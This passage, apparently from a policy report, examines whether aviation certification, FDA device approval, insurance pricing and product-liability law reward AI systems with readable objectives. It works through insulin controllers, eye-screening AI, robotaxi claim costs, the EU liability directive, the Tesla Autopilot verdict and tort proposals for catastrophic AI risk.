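Safety failures in aviation are expensive and hard to hide. A mid-air collision over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978, and another over Cerritos, California, killed 82 in 1986. Kochenderfer and colleagues say these two in particular persuaded Congress that aircraft needed collision-avoidance equipment. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing billions of dollars. Manufacturers and airlines therefore have their own reasons to pay for verification, and voters can see why the rules exist.

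### Where the precedent is weak

DO-178C, the standard used to certify aircraft software, favours readable objectives only as a side effect. It requires evidence that code matches its requirements, and most certified software has no objective in the sense of a formula that ranks actions. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, was certified even though its engineers had partly forgotten what its rules were for. A learned system could also be certified if its developers found acceptable evidence that didn't involve reading its goals. The FAA and EASA are now working out what that evidence would be.

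Aviation authorities also never had to reject a rival that performed far better, such as a learned flight controller that halved fuel consumption or cut accidents by 90%. ACAS X had both the readable objective and the better results, so it needed no protection from a stronger competitor.

Multicore processors are the closest thing to a test of how certification affects the adoption of a much better technology. They offered several times the computing capacity but could not be verified with the old methods. The authorities spent years working out what evidence to accept and then allowed them in aircraft, which suggests that certification delays such a technology but does not exclude it permanently.

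Aircraft makers could wait for certification because airliners stay in service for decades and their competitors had to wait too. In frontier AI, effective compute grows by a factor of 10 to 50 each year at the growth rates used earlier, so a two-year wait for approval would leave a certified system with 100 to 2,500 times less effective compute than unrestricted rivals.

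## Did medical device approval favour designs that can be inspected?

Aviation authorities still keep learned components out of the most critical software, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised neural networks for years. Medicine is therefore a better test of whether approval itself favours inspectable designs. Engineers can use either inspectable designs or neural networks for insulin dosing and eye screening.

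### Insulin controllers with a written cost

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. High glucose damages the body over years, while very low glucose can make a person pass out within minutes. An automated insulin system has a sensor that measures glucose, a program called the controller that sets the insulin dose, and a pump that delivers it.

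A model predictive controller forecasts glucose over the next few hours for many possible series of doses, and picks the series with the lowest written cost. A simple version of the cost is

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (g_k - g^*)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{N} u_k^2$$

where $g_k$ is the predicted glucose at step $k$, $g^*$ is the target, $u_k$ is the insulin given on top of the usual background dose, and $\lambda$ sets how reluctant the controller is to give extra. The controller delivers only the first dose in the series and repeats the calculation when the next reading arrives.

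In a single-step example with invented numbers, glucose will be 10 mmol/L without extra insulin. The target is 6 mmol/L, and each extra unit of insulin lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L.

| Extra units | Predicted glucose | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 22 |

With $\lambda$ at 1, the controller gives two units. An engineer who finds that too aggressive can raise $\lambda$ to 2, and the controller then gives one. The controller's objective passes the practical test for being inspectable because this edit changes the dose without retraining. The forecast can still be wrong, for example if the patient is about to eat lunch and hasn't told the system.

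Some controllers are simpler and make no forecast. A PID controller adds up three terms:

$$u = K_P\, e + K_I \int e \, dt + K_D \frac{de}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is how far glucose is above target. The dose rises if glucose is high, if it has been high for a while, or if it is climbing. Fuzzy controllers use rules such as "if glucose is high and rising, give more". People can read and edit both kinds of controller, but neither compares possible doses against a stated goal. In that respect they resemble TCAS, the older collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

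### What the insulin trials measured

*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* tested a model predictive controller on 36 adults. Each spent 12 days with the controller and 12 days with a sensor and an ordinary pump. For safety, the researchers had made the controller less aggressive than an earlier version. With the controller, the median share of time with glucose in the healthy range rose from 61% to 69%, or by nearly two hours a day. Time below the range fell from 3.5% to 1.6%, or by about 27 minutes a day.

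These are good results for a readable objective, but they don't measure a performance penalty, because the comparison was with a pump that had no such automation. The trials that Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2022) set out to collect in *Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm* don't measure one either, because they compare predictive, PID and fuzzy controllers with conventional insulin therapy.

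The end-to-end rival would be a network trained by reinforcement learning. It would try doses on simulated patients and receive a reward whenever glucose stayed in range. Its developers could even use the negative of the cost $J$ as the reward, but, as with the driving network CaRL, the system would not use the formula once it was running.

According to *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*, the FDA approved a simulator as a substitute for preclinical trials of automated insulin pumps. The universities of Virginia and Padova introduced it in 2008 with 300 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. If a network trained in this simulator and then beat a controller with a written cost function there, it would have much the same advantage that PDM-Closed had in nuPlan, because its design would fit the test. Only a comparison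 in people could show whether the written cost function reduces performance.

The performance penalty for an inspectable design is probably small in glucose control. A glucose reading is a single number, so very little information is lost between the sensor and the controller, unlike in driving. Most of the useful information that the controller lacks, such as what the patient is about to eat, isn't in the sensor data, so a neural network couldn't find it there either.

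### The FDA's category for replaceable controllers

In July 2019 Tandem Diabetes Care asked the FDA to classify its controller, Control-IQ, as a new type of device. The FDA agreed five months later, and *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the rules. The category treats the controller as a separate product that works with any sensor and pump meeting its specifications, so a patient could in principle change the controller and keep the pump.

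The maker must supply clinical data from realistic use, show that patients can operate the device safely, and trace every hazard to a measure that controls it. The controller must also stay safe if it loses contact with the pump or receives readings outside the expected limits, and it must record its commands, alarms and faults.

None of this requires a cost function. The record would show that the controller ordered two units at three o'clock, but not why. Certifiers of aircraft software trace requirements to code, but the FDA asks for hazards to be traced to safeguards. The maker of a neural network could meet that demand by, for example, capping the dose. The standard interface might even help makers of opaque controllers, since they wouldn't have to build a pump.

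Later controllers can use a quicker route by showing that they are equivalent to one already on the market. Insulet has used this route for its Omnipod product line, which includes the model predictive controller tested in *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* (Buckingham, Christiansen and colleagues, 2018). The FDA (2025) cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm in December, less than six months after receiving the application. So controllers with written objectives have done well under these rules, though the rules did not favour them for having written objectives.

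### Eye screening with named lesions

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye in an ordinary doctor's surgery. It was the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image.

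IDx-DR detects the signs that eye doctors look for. It has separate detectors for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Most of the detectors are neural networks, which the developers trained on more than a million small pieces of retinal images. A separately trained algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single result. The alternative is to train one network on whole photographs labelled only with the severity of the disease, so that the network learns which features indicate disease.

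The detectors make some of the system's reasons readable. If IDx-DR detects bleeding, an engineer can check that part of the image. But the detections are a record of what the system found, like the list of objects a Waymo car detects, and not an objective. The nearest thing to an objective in a screening system is its threshold, which sets how many needless referrals are worth accepting to avoid missing a patient, and a network trained on whole images has one too.

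### The trial behind the approval

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites to test the system, IDx-DR. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures for it after four hours' training. Certified photographers then took better pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing IDx-DR's results. IDx-DR's maker paid for the study, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it.

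The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, a sensitivity of about 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%, or 90.7% after correcting for the high-risk patients the researchers added partway through to get enough cases.

Abràmoff and colleagues describe these results as beating goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the statistical tests only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. Forty participants never received a complete expert grading. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still high enough to pass.

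An almost identical system had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. The ten-point drop came partly from worse photographs and a stricter reference standard, and inspecting the detectors in the laboratory would not have revealed the drop.

### The maker's argument and its rivals

Abràmoff and colleagues argue that detecting named lesions makes the system more reliable. Several detectors can respond to the same disease, so a small change in the image is less likely to change the result. The lesions also look the same whatever a patient's race, which should reduce the risk of bias. The trial found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy, which is consistent with this argument. But it had no second system for comparison, and with only 198 cases of disease it could easily have missed a modest difference between groups.

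*Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* reports a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% for EyeArt, the next autonomous system the FDA authorised for this job. The table applies both systems' figures to 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease (a number invented for illustration).

| | Patients found | Patients missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 174 | 26 | 74 |
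| EyeArt | 192 | 8 | 96 |

EyeArt would find 18 more patients and send 22 more healthy people to a specialist, which most doctors would probably consider a good trade. However, the figures come from separate trials with different participants, so the software may not account for all of the gap.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compared IDx-DR with another rival, RetCAD, on the same patients. IDx-DR leaned towards avoiding missed cases, while RetCAD balanced missed cases and false alarms more evenly. This suggests that much of the difference between such products comes from where their makers set the threshold. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, describe IDx-DR as producing a category and RetCAD as producing a number. A clinic can set its own cut-off on a number, so RetCAD may be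 easier to adjust to local needs.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of using named lesions. Researchers could isolate it by training two systems on the same photographs, as Koh and colleagues did with birds and knee x-rays.

### More than 1,600 authorisations

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries up to June 2026. The FDA authorised 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Some products appear more than once because new versions get their own entries, and Alshahrani estimates that the list contains 1,195 distinct devices.

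Each entry lists a date, submission number, device name, company, review panel and product code, but not whether the device is a neural network or a short list of rules. Nobody can therefore count the opaque devices from the list alone. But 76% of the entries are for radiology, and *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) attributes that share to how well deep learning works on images.

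About 96% of the entries came through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The comparison covers technology as well as intended use and performance, so reviewers could have used it to hold back neural networks, but they evidently didn't. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers 168 devices authorised in 2024. The 510(k) applications among them cited 141 different earlier devices as their main comparison, 50 of which did not use machine learning. At least 50 learned systems therefore passed as equivalent to conventional devices. The median 510(k) review took 151 days, compared with 372 for new types of device.

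### How much evidence the FDA required

IDx-DR's trial was unusually thorough. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) describes a study of 903 devices, only 56% of which had clinical performance studies available when the FDA cleared them. Among the 168 devices from 2024, 29% of the public summaries included both sensitivity and specificity.

Evidence that patients end up healthier is much rarer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three had results on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

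*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* notes that public summaries may leave out data that the FDA saw, so reviewers probably knew more than these counts suggest. Still, most makers had to show that a device did a specific job about as well as an existing one, often by measuring its accuracy on stored images, and "demonstrated outcomes" overstates that requirement. Opaque designs could meet it just as well as readable ones, which were not exempt from it.

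### Updates without a new review

An engineer can change a weight in a cost function in a minute, but the maker may have to wait months to sell the changed device. The FDA reviews a fixed version of a device and generally requires another submission for later changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). At the 2024 median review time of 151 days, a company that updated its software twice a year would have a version under review for about ten months of the year. The approval process therefore reduces the practical advantage of an objective that people can edit.

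Since 2022 the law has let makers avoid some of these reviews with a predetermined change control plan. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks the maker to describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. In 2024 only 28 of the 168 devices had such a plan.

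These plans work for opaque networks. Fibresolve, which helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, used one for an update built on a vision transformer, a type of neural network for images. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers also had to keep the test patients out of the training data and check that the update was no worse for particular groups of patients. They did not have to explain what had changed inside the network. In the break-even condition, the plans lower $r_E$, the compliance cost of the end-to-end design, and so reduce the shortfall that a readable rival can bear.

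### Safety classes for software

An international standard, IEC 62304, also covers how developers write and maintain medical software. It assigns software to class A if a failure cannot injure anyone, class B if a failure could cause only a non-serious injury, and class C if a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. Higher classes require more work. A draft second edition would merge B and C and extend the standard to more healthcare software and AI, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025).

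As in aviation, developers can put parts of a product in different classes if they can show that the parts are sufficiently separate. The consultancy Johner Institute notes that this reduces the documentation they must produce. In an insulin system, the part that calculates doses would be in class C, but a screen that shows last week's step count could be in class A.

A program's safety class depends on what a failure could do to the patient. A program that sets insulin doses belongs in class C whether it minimises a written objective or runs a neural network. Modular designs may save some paperwork because they have more boundaries between parts, but a developer can separate a neural network that sets doses from a step counter just as easily.

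### A rule that does reward readable reasons

American law gives one large advantage to software that clinicians can check. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional and let them independently review the basis for those recommendations. Qualifying software needs no FDA authorisation, which could save its maker months of review and the cost of supporting studies.

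But the rule concerns the reasons for a recommendation, which a program can display without having a readable objective. It also doesn't benefit the systems with the most freedom to act, for which a readable objective would matter most. These include insulin controllers that act by themselves and IDx-DR, which is designed to work without a clinician reading the image.

FDA reviewers may also be giving readability some informal weight. *If Your AI Can't Explain Itself, Can FDA Authorize It?*, an opinion article in the trade publication MedTech Intelligence, reports that the FDA's letters asking for more information increasingly cite a missing explanation of how a model reaches its output. The article gives no figures and notes that the FDA has no separate guidance on explainability. Authorisations are at a record high, so any such pressure has not kept many networks off the market.

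### Why narrow tasks made inspection unnecessary

The FDA could approve these devices without inspecting their objectives because the devices do small, fixed jobs. Experts can agree on whether a photograph shows retinopathy, a contractor can lock the software, and a few hundred patients are enough to estimate how often the software is wrong. The FDA rewarded devices for passing such tests, so inspectability helped only where it made a device more accurate or reduced the cost of the paperwork.

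A general-purpose model can answer any medical question, so no single trial can cover all its uses. Mesko found that by September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, the type of AI behind chatbots. The FDA is considering a "competency assessment", which it outlined in a discussion paper in August. The assessment is loosely modelled on the way doctors train and qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Medical examiners assess doctors without being able to read their goals, and under this approach a model with a written objective would face the same tests as any other.

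## Do liability and insurance reward inspectable designs?

Approval authorities judge a product mainly before it goes on sale, while courts and insurers deal with later accidents and decide how much of the cost the company pays. If an inspectable objective reduces what the company pays, the company can bear a larger performance penalty.

A company can be liable for harm on several grounds. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*. In a design-defect case, American courts usually ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost, or whether the product was less safe than ordinary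 buyers expect.

An inspectable objective saves money under any of these rules if it makes accidents rarer or less serious. It can also help a company defend itself in court. Suppose a car swerves to avoid a child and injures a cyclist. If the car chose its path using a written score, engineers can rerun the scene and show that every other candidate path would have hit the child. The maker of an end-to-end car can rerun the scene too, but it has no list of rejected paths. This advantage matters most when the company's choices are in dispute, and less under strict liability, where having weighed the options sensibly is no defence.

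### When the written trade-off is the evidence

A readable objective can also help plaintiffs. The best-known example is the litigation over the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. In 1978 a California jury awarded a severely burned teenager $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that amount in 1981. The court objected that Ford had known of the danger and weighed lives against the cost of repairs, a few dollars per car.

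People mostly remember the case for a Ford memo that the jury never saw. The memo was written for regulators and concerned fuel leaks in rollovers across the whole American industry. It compared the $137 million cost of safer fuel systems in 12.5 million vehicles with $49.5 million in avoided deaths, burns and damaged vehicles, counting each death as $200,000. The memo still damaged Ford's reputation for decades, which shows how people react to such a calculation.

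A planner's cost function contains many calculations like this. If it assigns 10,000 penalty points to a collision and one to each second of delay (invented figures), a lawyer can tell the jury that the company thought hitting a pedestrian was no worse than arriving two hours and 47 minutes late. A network may make worse trade-offs, but nobody has written them down. This gives companies a legal reason to avoid written objectives, in addition to the difficulty of codifying human values that Tesla's AI chief described.

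The risk is smaller for rules that set no price, such as Mobileye's minimum following distance, although someone still has to choose the distance. End-to-end developers also risk embarrassing disclosures, because a court can read their training rewards, test thresholds and emails.

### What a liability differential is worth

The liability differential is the gap between two designs in the accident costs that their maker or operator can expect to pay. Those costs depend on how often people claim and how much each claim costs, as the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Property damage liability coverage* (2025) explains. Let $V$ be what a mile of driving is worth to buyers, $f$ the number of claims per mile and $m$ the mean claim. To make up for a 5% loss of value, a design has to eliminate a share of claims equal to

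$$x = \frac{0.05\,V}{f m}$$

The numbers below are illustrative, because they combine figures from different places and years.

The claim rates come from a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Jang (2026) reports in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that Waymo's cars had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers would have had. Human drivers therefore cause about three property claims and one injury claim per million miles. Verisk's *2024 Executive Insights* (2024) gives average claims on personal car policies of $5,844 for property and $25,118 for injury. At those averages, claims against human drivers cost about 4.3 cents a mile.

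*Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (Axios, 2026) reports an average Tesla robotaxi fare in San Francisco of $1.99 per kilometre, or about $3.20 a mile. If we take that fare as the value of a mile, five per cent of it is 16 cents.

| Claims as frequent as | Cost of claims per mile | Penalty offset by ending all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers' | 4.3 cents | 1.3% |
| Waymo's | 0.4 cents | 0.1% |

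For a car that crashes as often as people do, the formula gives $x$ = 16/4.3, or about 370%. No design can prevent more than 100% of its accidents, so savings on ordinary claims can't make up for a 5% loss of value. Waymo's fares were about three times Tesla's, which makes the target about three times as high.

However, personal car policies cap what an insurer pays, and a jury may award more against a large company than against an ordinary driver. If the mean claim were ten times higher, a 37% cut from the human rate would be enough. Rare, very large awards matter even more. In a case described below, a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. One extra award of that size every 1.5 billion miles would cost 16 cents a mile, so avoiding it would offset the whole 5%. Waymo's driverless cars had covered less than a fifth of that distance by June 2026, so nobody yet has enough data to tell whether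 one design leads to such awards more often than another.

### How insurers price self-driving cars

Insurers usually set prices by what has already happened. When they have little experience of a particular risk, they mix its own record with that of similar risks. In the standard formula, the weight on its own record is

$$Z = \frac{w}{w + K}$$

where $w$ is the amount of experience, such as miles driven, and $K$ is larger when the record is noisy or when the risks differ little from each other. Jang applied this to 648 crashes involving Waymo cars in four cities. Phoenix had 2.9 crashes per million miles, the four cities together had 5.6, and Phoenix's weight was 0.455. Its estimated rate is therefore 0.455 × 2.9 + 0.545 × 5.6, or about 4.4. Austin had far fewer miles, and its own record got a weight of only 0.115. (These are all reported crashes, most of which never lead to a claim.)

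Jang's fuller model adds road features, weather, time of day and software version, and treats each new version as a possible change in risk. It does not account for whether a written score or a network chooses the path.

Inspection could be useful to an insurer when a service has little crash history. For a new service in Miami, Jang's model gives a 95% range of 0.05 to 11 crashes per million miles. An insurer that could read what had changed in the planner might be able to narrow that range and charge less for uncertainty. But much of the uncertainty comes from the roads and from what the car fails to detect, and the objective contains little information about either.

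The clearest insurance discount for driving software so far goes to an end-to-end system, Tesla's FSD. The insurer Lemonade charges about 50% less per mile when FSD is switched on, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla gives Lemonade data from the car, which lets the insurer tell FSD miles from human-driven ones and predict risk partly from the software version. Lemonade attributes the discount to "what the data shows to be significantly reduced risk", according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026).

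Lemonade's per-mile rates are typically a few cents, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026). If the normal rate were 4 cents, the discount would save $240 a year for an owner who drove 12,000 miles a year on FSD. A maker of readable planners could get a similar discount if its cars crashed less often, but the discount would be for the crash record, so a competitor with the same record would get it too.

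### Policies that exclude AI, and policies made for it

Insurers have much less loss data on AI outside driving. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI rarely appear. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies.

Verisk's ISO unit, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has published three optional exclusions for harm from generative AI that apply to different parts of a company's general liability insurance. The insurer Berkley's exclusion, for policies that cover directors and professional errors, is broader and applies to any use of AI. In July nobody knew how many insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026).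 Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November AI exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies.

The ISO exclusions come closest to treating designs differently by architecture, because they apply to generative AI. A warehouse robot with a hand-written cost function is not generative AI, so its owner would stay covered, while the owner of a robot controlled by a language model might not. But coverage doesn't depend on whether the design is inspectable. An opaque network that only recognises parcels isn't generative either, so its owner would also stay covered. Berkley's wording makes no exception for inspectable AI.

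New policies cover some of what older ones exclude. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will sell one to American businesses that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy pays after an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or running up charges in an endless loop. All three examples concern the agent's behaviour rather than its design.

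The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) assesses systems before anything goes wrong, combining a standard, an audit and insurance. Reinsurance News reports that AIUC ties the price and availability of cover directly to audit results. The standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas, including safety, security and reliability, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

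AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The controls are a list of approved payment tools, a transaction limit, records of every tool call and optional human approval. An auditor then tries to make the agent break the limits. AIUC's approach therefore rewards a validation layer but doesn't assess what the agent is trying to achieve. It also recommends treating an agent's written reasoning as an unverified explanation.

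| Price or policy | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Jang's pricing model | Crashes, location, conditions, software version |
| Lemonade's FSD discount | Driving data, software version |
| ISO exclusions | Whether the AI is generative |
| Berkley's exclusion | Whether AI was involved |
| Cowbell's policy | What the AI did |
| AIUC's policy | Audit results |

None of these offers a lower price for an inspectable objective. AIUC's audit may come closest, since a company might pass its tests more easily if engineers can correct the objective directly. Insurers may also change how they price agents. The broker Lockton expects underwriting to change as human safeguards become less effective, according to *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026). But that change concerns how independently an agent acts, not whether anyone can read its goals.

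### Disclosure and presumed defects in the EU

European law may soon reward inspectable designs more than insurers have. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is hard when the product is a neural network.

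Under the directive, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an easily understandable way, if that is proportionate, and must take trade secrets into account. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

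If disclosure isn't enough, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both where proving them is excessively difficult for the claimant, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that they likely exist. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

A manufacturer with a written objective can disclose the formula, its weights and the scores at the time of the accident. This disclosure costs little and is easy to understand, and it leaves the claimant less able to argue that technical complexity prevented proof. The manufacturer of an end-to-end system can hand over billions of weights, but a judge can't learn anything from them, so the presumption is more likely to apply.

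Suppose, using invented figures, that injury claims average €200,000 and that claimants win 30% of cases when they have to prove a defect and 50% when the court presumes one. The presumption costs the manufacturer an average of €40,000 per claim. At human drivers' rate of one injury claim per million miles, that is 4 cents a mile, or about 1.3% of a €3.20 fare. At Waymo's injury rate, it is about 0.3 cents a mile. On these figures, the rules on evidence could raise the break-even penalty for a robotaxi by at most about one percentage point.

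Other parts of the directive have mixed effects on inspectable designs. Courts also presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, so a car that drives into a parked lorry is treated the same whatever its software. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is easier for an unexpected behaviour in a neural network than for a missing term in a published formula. But manufacturers remain responsible for software they control, including for failing to supply updates needed for safety, and this favours designs that engineers can fix by editing one number.

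A claimant can't prove a defect just by showing that a better product exists, so a safer readable planner on the market would not by itself make an end-to-end rival defective. The directive also covers only harm to people, their data and their property, and excludes property used solely for business. If one of the port's trucks crushed a trailer full of freight, the port or its customer would have to rely on other law.

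A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission put forward in 2022, would have covered more of those cases. It applied to claims based on fault, including claims against companies that use AI rather than make it. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under some conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National rules on fault therefore still determine, for example, what someone must prove after an opaque hiring system unfairly rejects them.

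### What the Tesla jury decided

The largest damages award over driving software so far did not depend on whether anyone could inspect the software's objective. It arose from a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour while its driver looked for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

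In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make the driver inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla had reportedly refused to settle for $60 million.

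Tesla's driving software still relied heavily on hand-written code in 2019, but this did not protect the company from liability. A readable planner does not help if the fault is in how the company monitors the driver or describes the product to buyers.

The appeal could affect inspectable designs more than the trial did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and describes a brief that opposes any duty to adopt non-standard safety features. An association of property and casualty insurers joined the Chamber in the brief. If the court agrees with them, claimants would struggle to argue that a company should have used a readable planner when most companies do not. If it disagrees, claimants could present planners like PDM-Closed as a reasonable alternative design, although they would need better evidence than simulator scores.

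Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three state attorneys general have asked the court to throw out the verdict or cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. The cap would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's share of the compensation.

### When the maker accepts liability

A company can also take on liability voluntarily. The maker of IDx-DR, the eye-screening system with separate lesion detectors, has accepted responsibility for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. This spares doctors from having to answer for results they had not checked.

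The readable lesions may help the company defend a diagnosis, but the trial probably did more to make the promise affordable, because it showed how often the system makes mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 people screened, IDx-DR missed 26 patients and EyeArt missed eight. If one in every thousand missed patients won $500,000 (an invented figure), the expected cost per person screened would be $13 for IDx-DR and $4 for EyeArt, so liability here rewards the system that misses fewer patients, regardless of how it finds them.

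### Losses too rare or too large to insure

The strongest safety argument for inspectable objectives concerns catastrophes, which ordinary liability handles worst. Insurers have no catastrophe claims to learn from. If 1,000 systems each run for a year without a catastrophe, the yearly risk per system could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A design with a tenth of that risk would probably have the same clean record and the same premium.

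Companies also can't pay more than they own. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer can expect to pay only $1 billion. If an inspectable objective halved the risk, society would gain $5 billion a year and the developer would save $0.5 billion. The developer would therefore accept a performance penalty that cost it up to $0.5 billion a year, a tenth of what would be worthwhile for society. These figures are invented and assume that courts still work after such a disaster.

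Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes collecting the missing money earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that its developer can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same behaviour risked. In the example, $9 billion of expected harm goes unpaid each year. If the system also has a one-in-ten chance each year of a smaller accident, the court would have to add

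$$\frac{\$9 \text{ billion}}{0.1} = \$90 \text{ billion}$$

to the damages for that accident. The developer would then expect to pay the full $10 billion, and halving both the catastrophic risk and the added damages would save it $5 billion. An inspectable objective that really reduced the risk would now be worth as much to the developer as to everyone else.

Existing American law would not allow this. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the argument, notes that current law generally requires proof of negligence and strictly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive awards should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the smaller accident caused $100 million of damage, Weil's award would be 900 times the compensation. The parties in Benavides are disputing a ratio of less than five.

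Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the judge accepted an expert's estimate of 1 in 100,000, the added damages would fall from $90 billion to $0.9 billion. A readable objective might help experts agree, but only if it described most of what determined the system's behaviour.

Companies might also prevent the small accidents and leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. In the example, a cheap filter that halved the number of smaller accidents would halve the punitive damages, even if it did nothing to prevent the catastrophe. A company would probably buy the filter before it rebuilt its system around a written objective. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and answers that courts should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. They would then add large damages only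 when preventing the smaller accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. This is sensible, but courts would have to estimate that correlation too.

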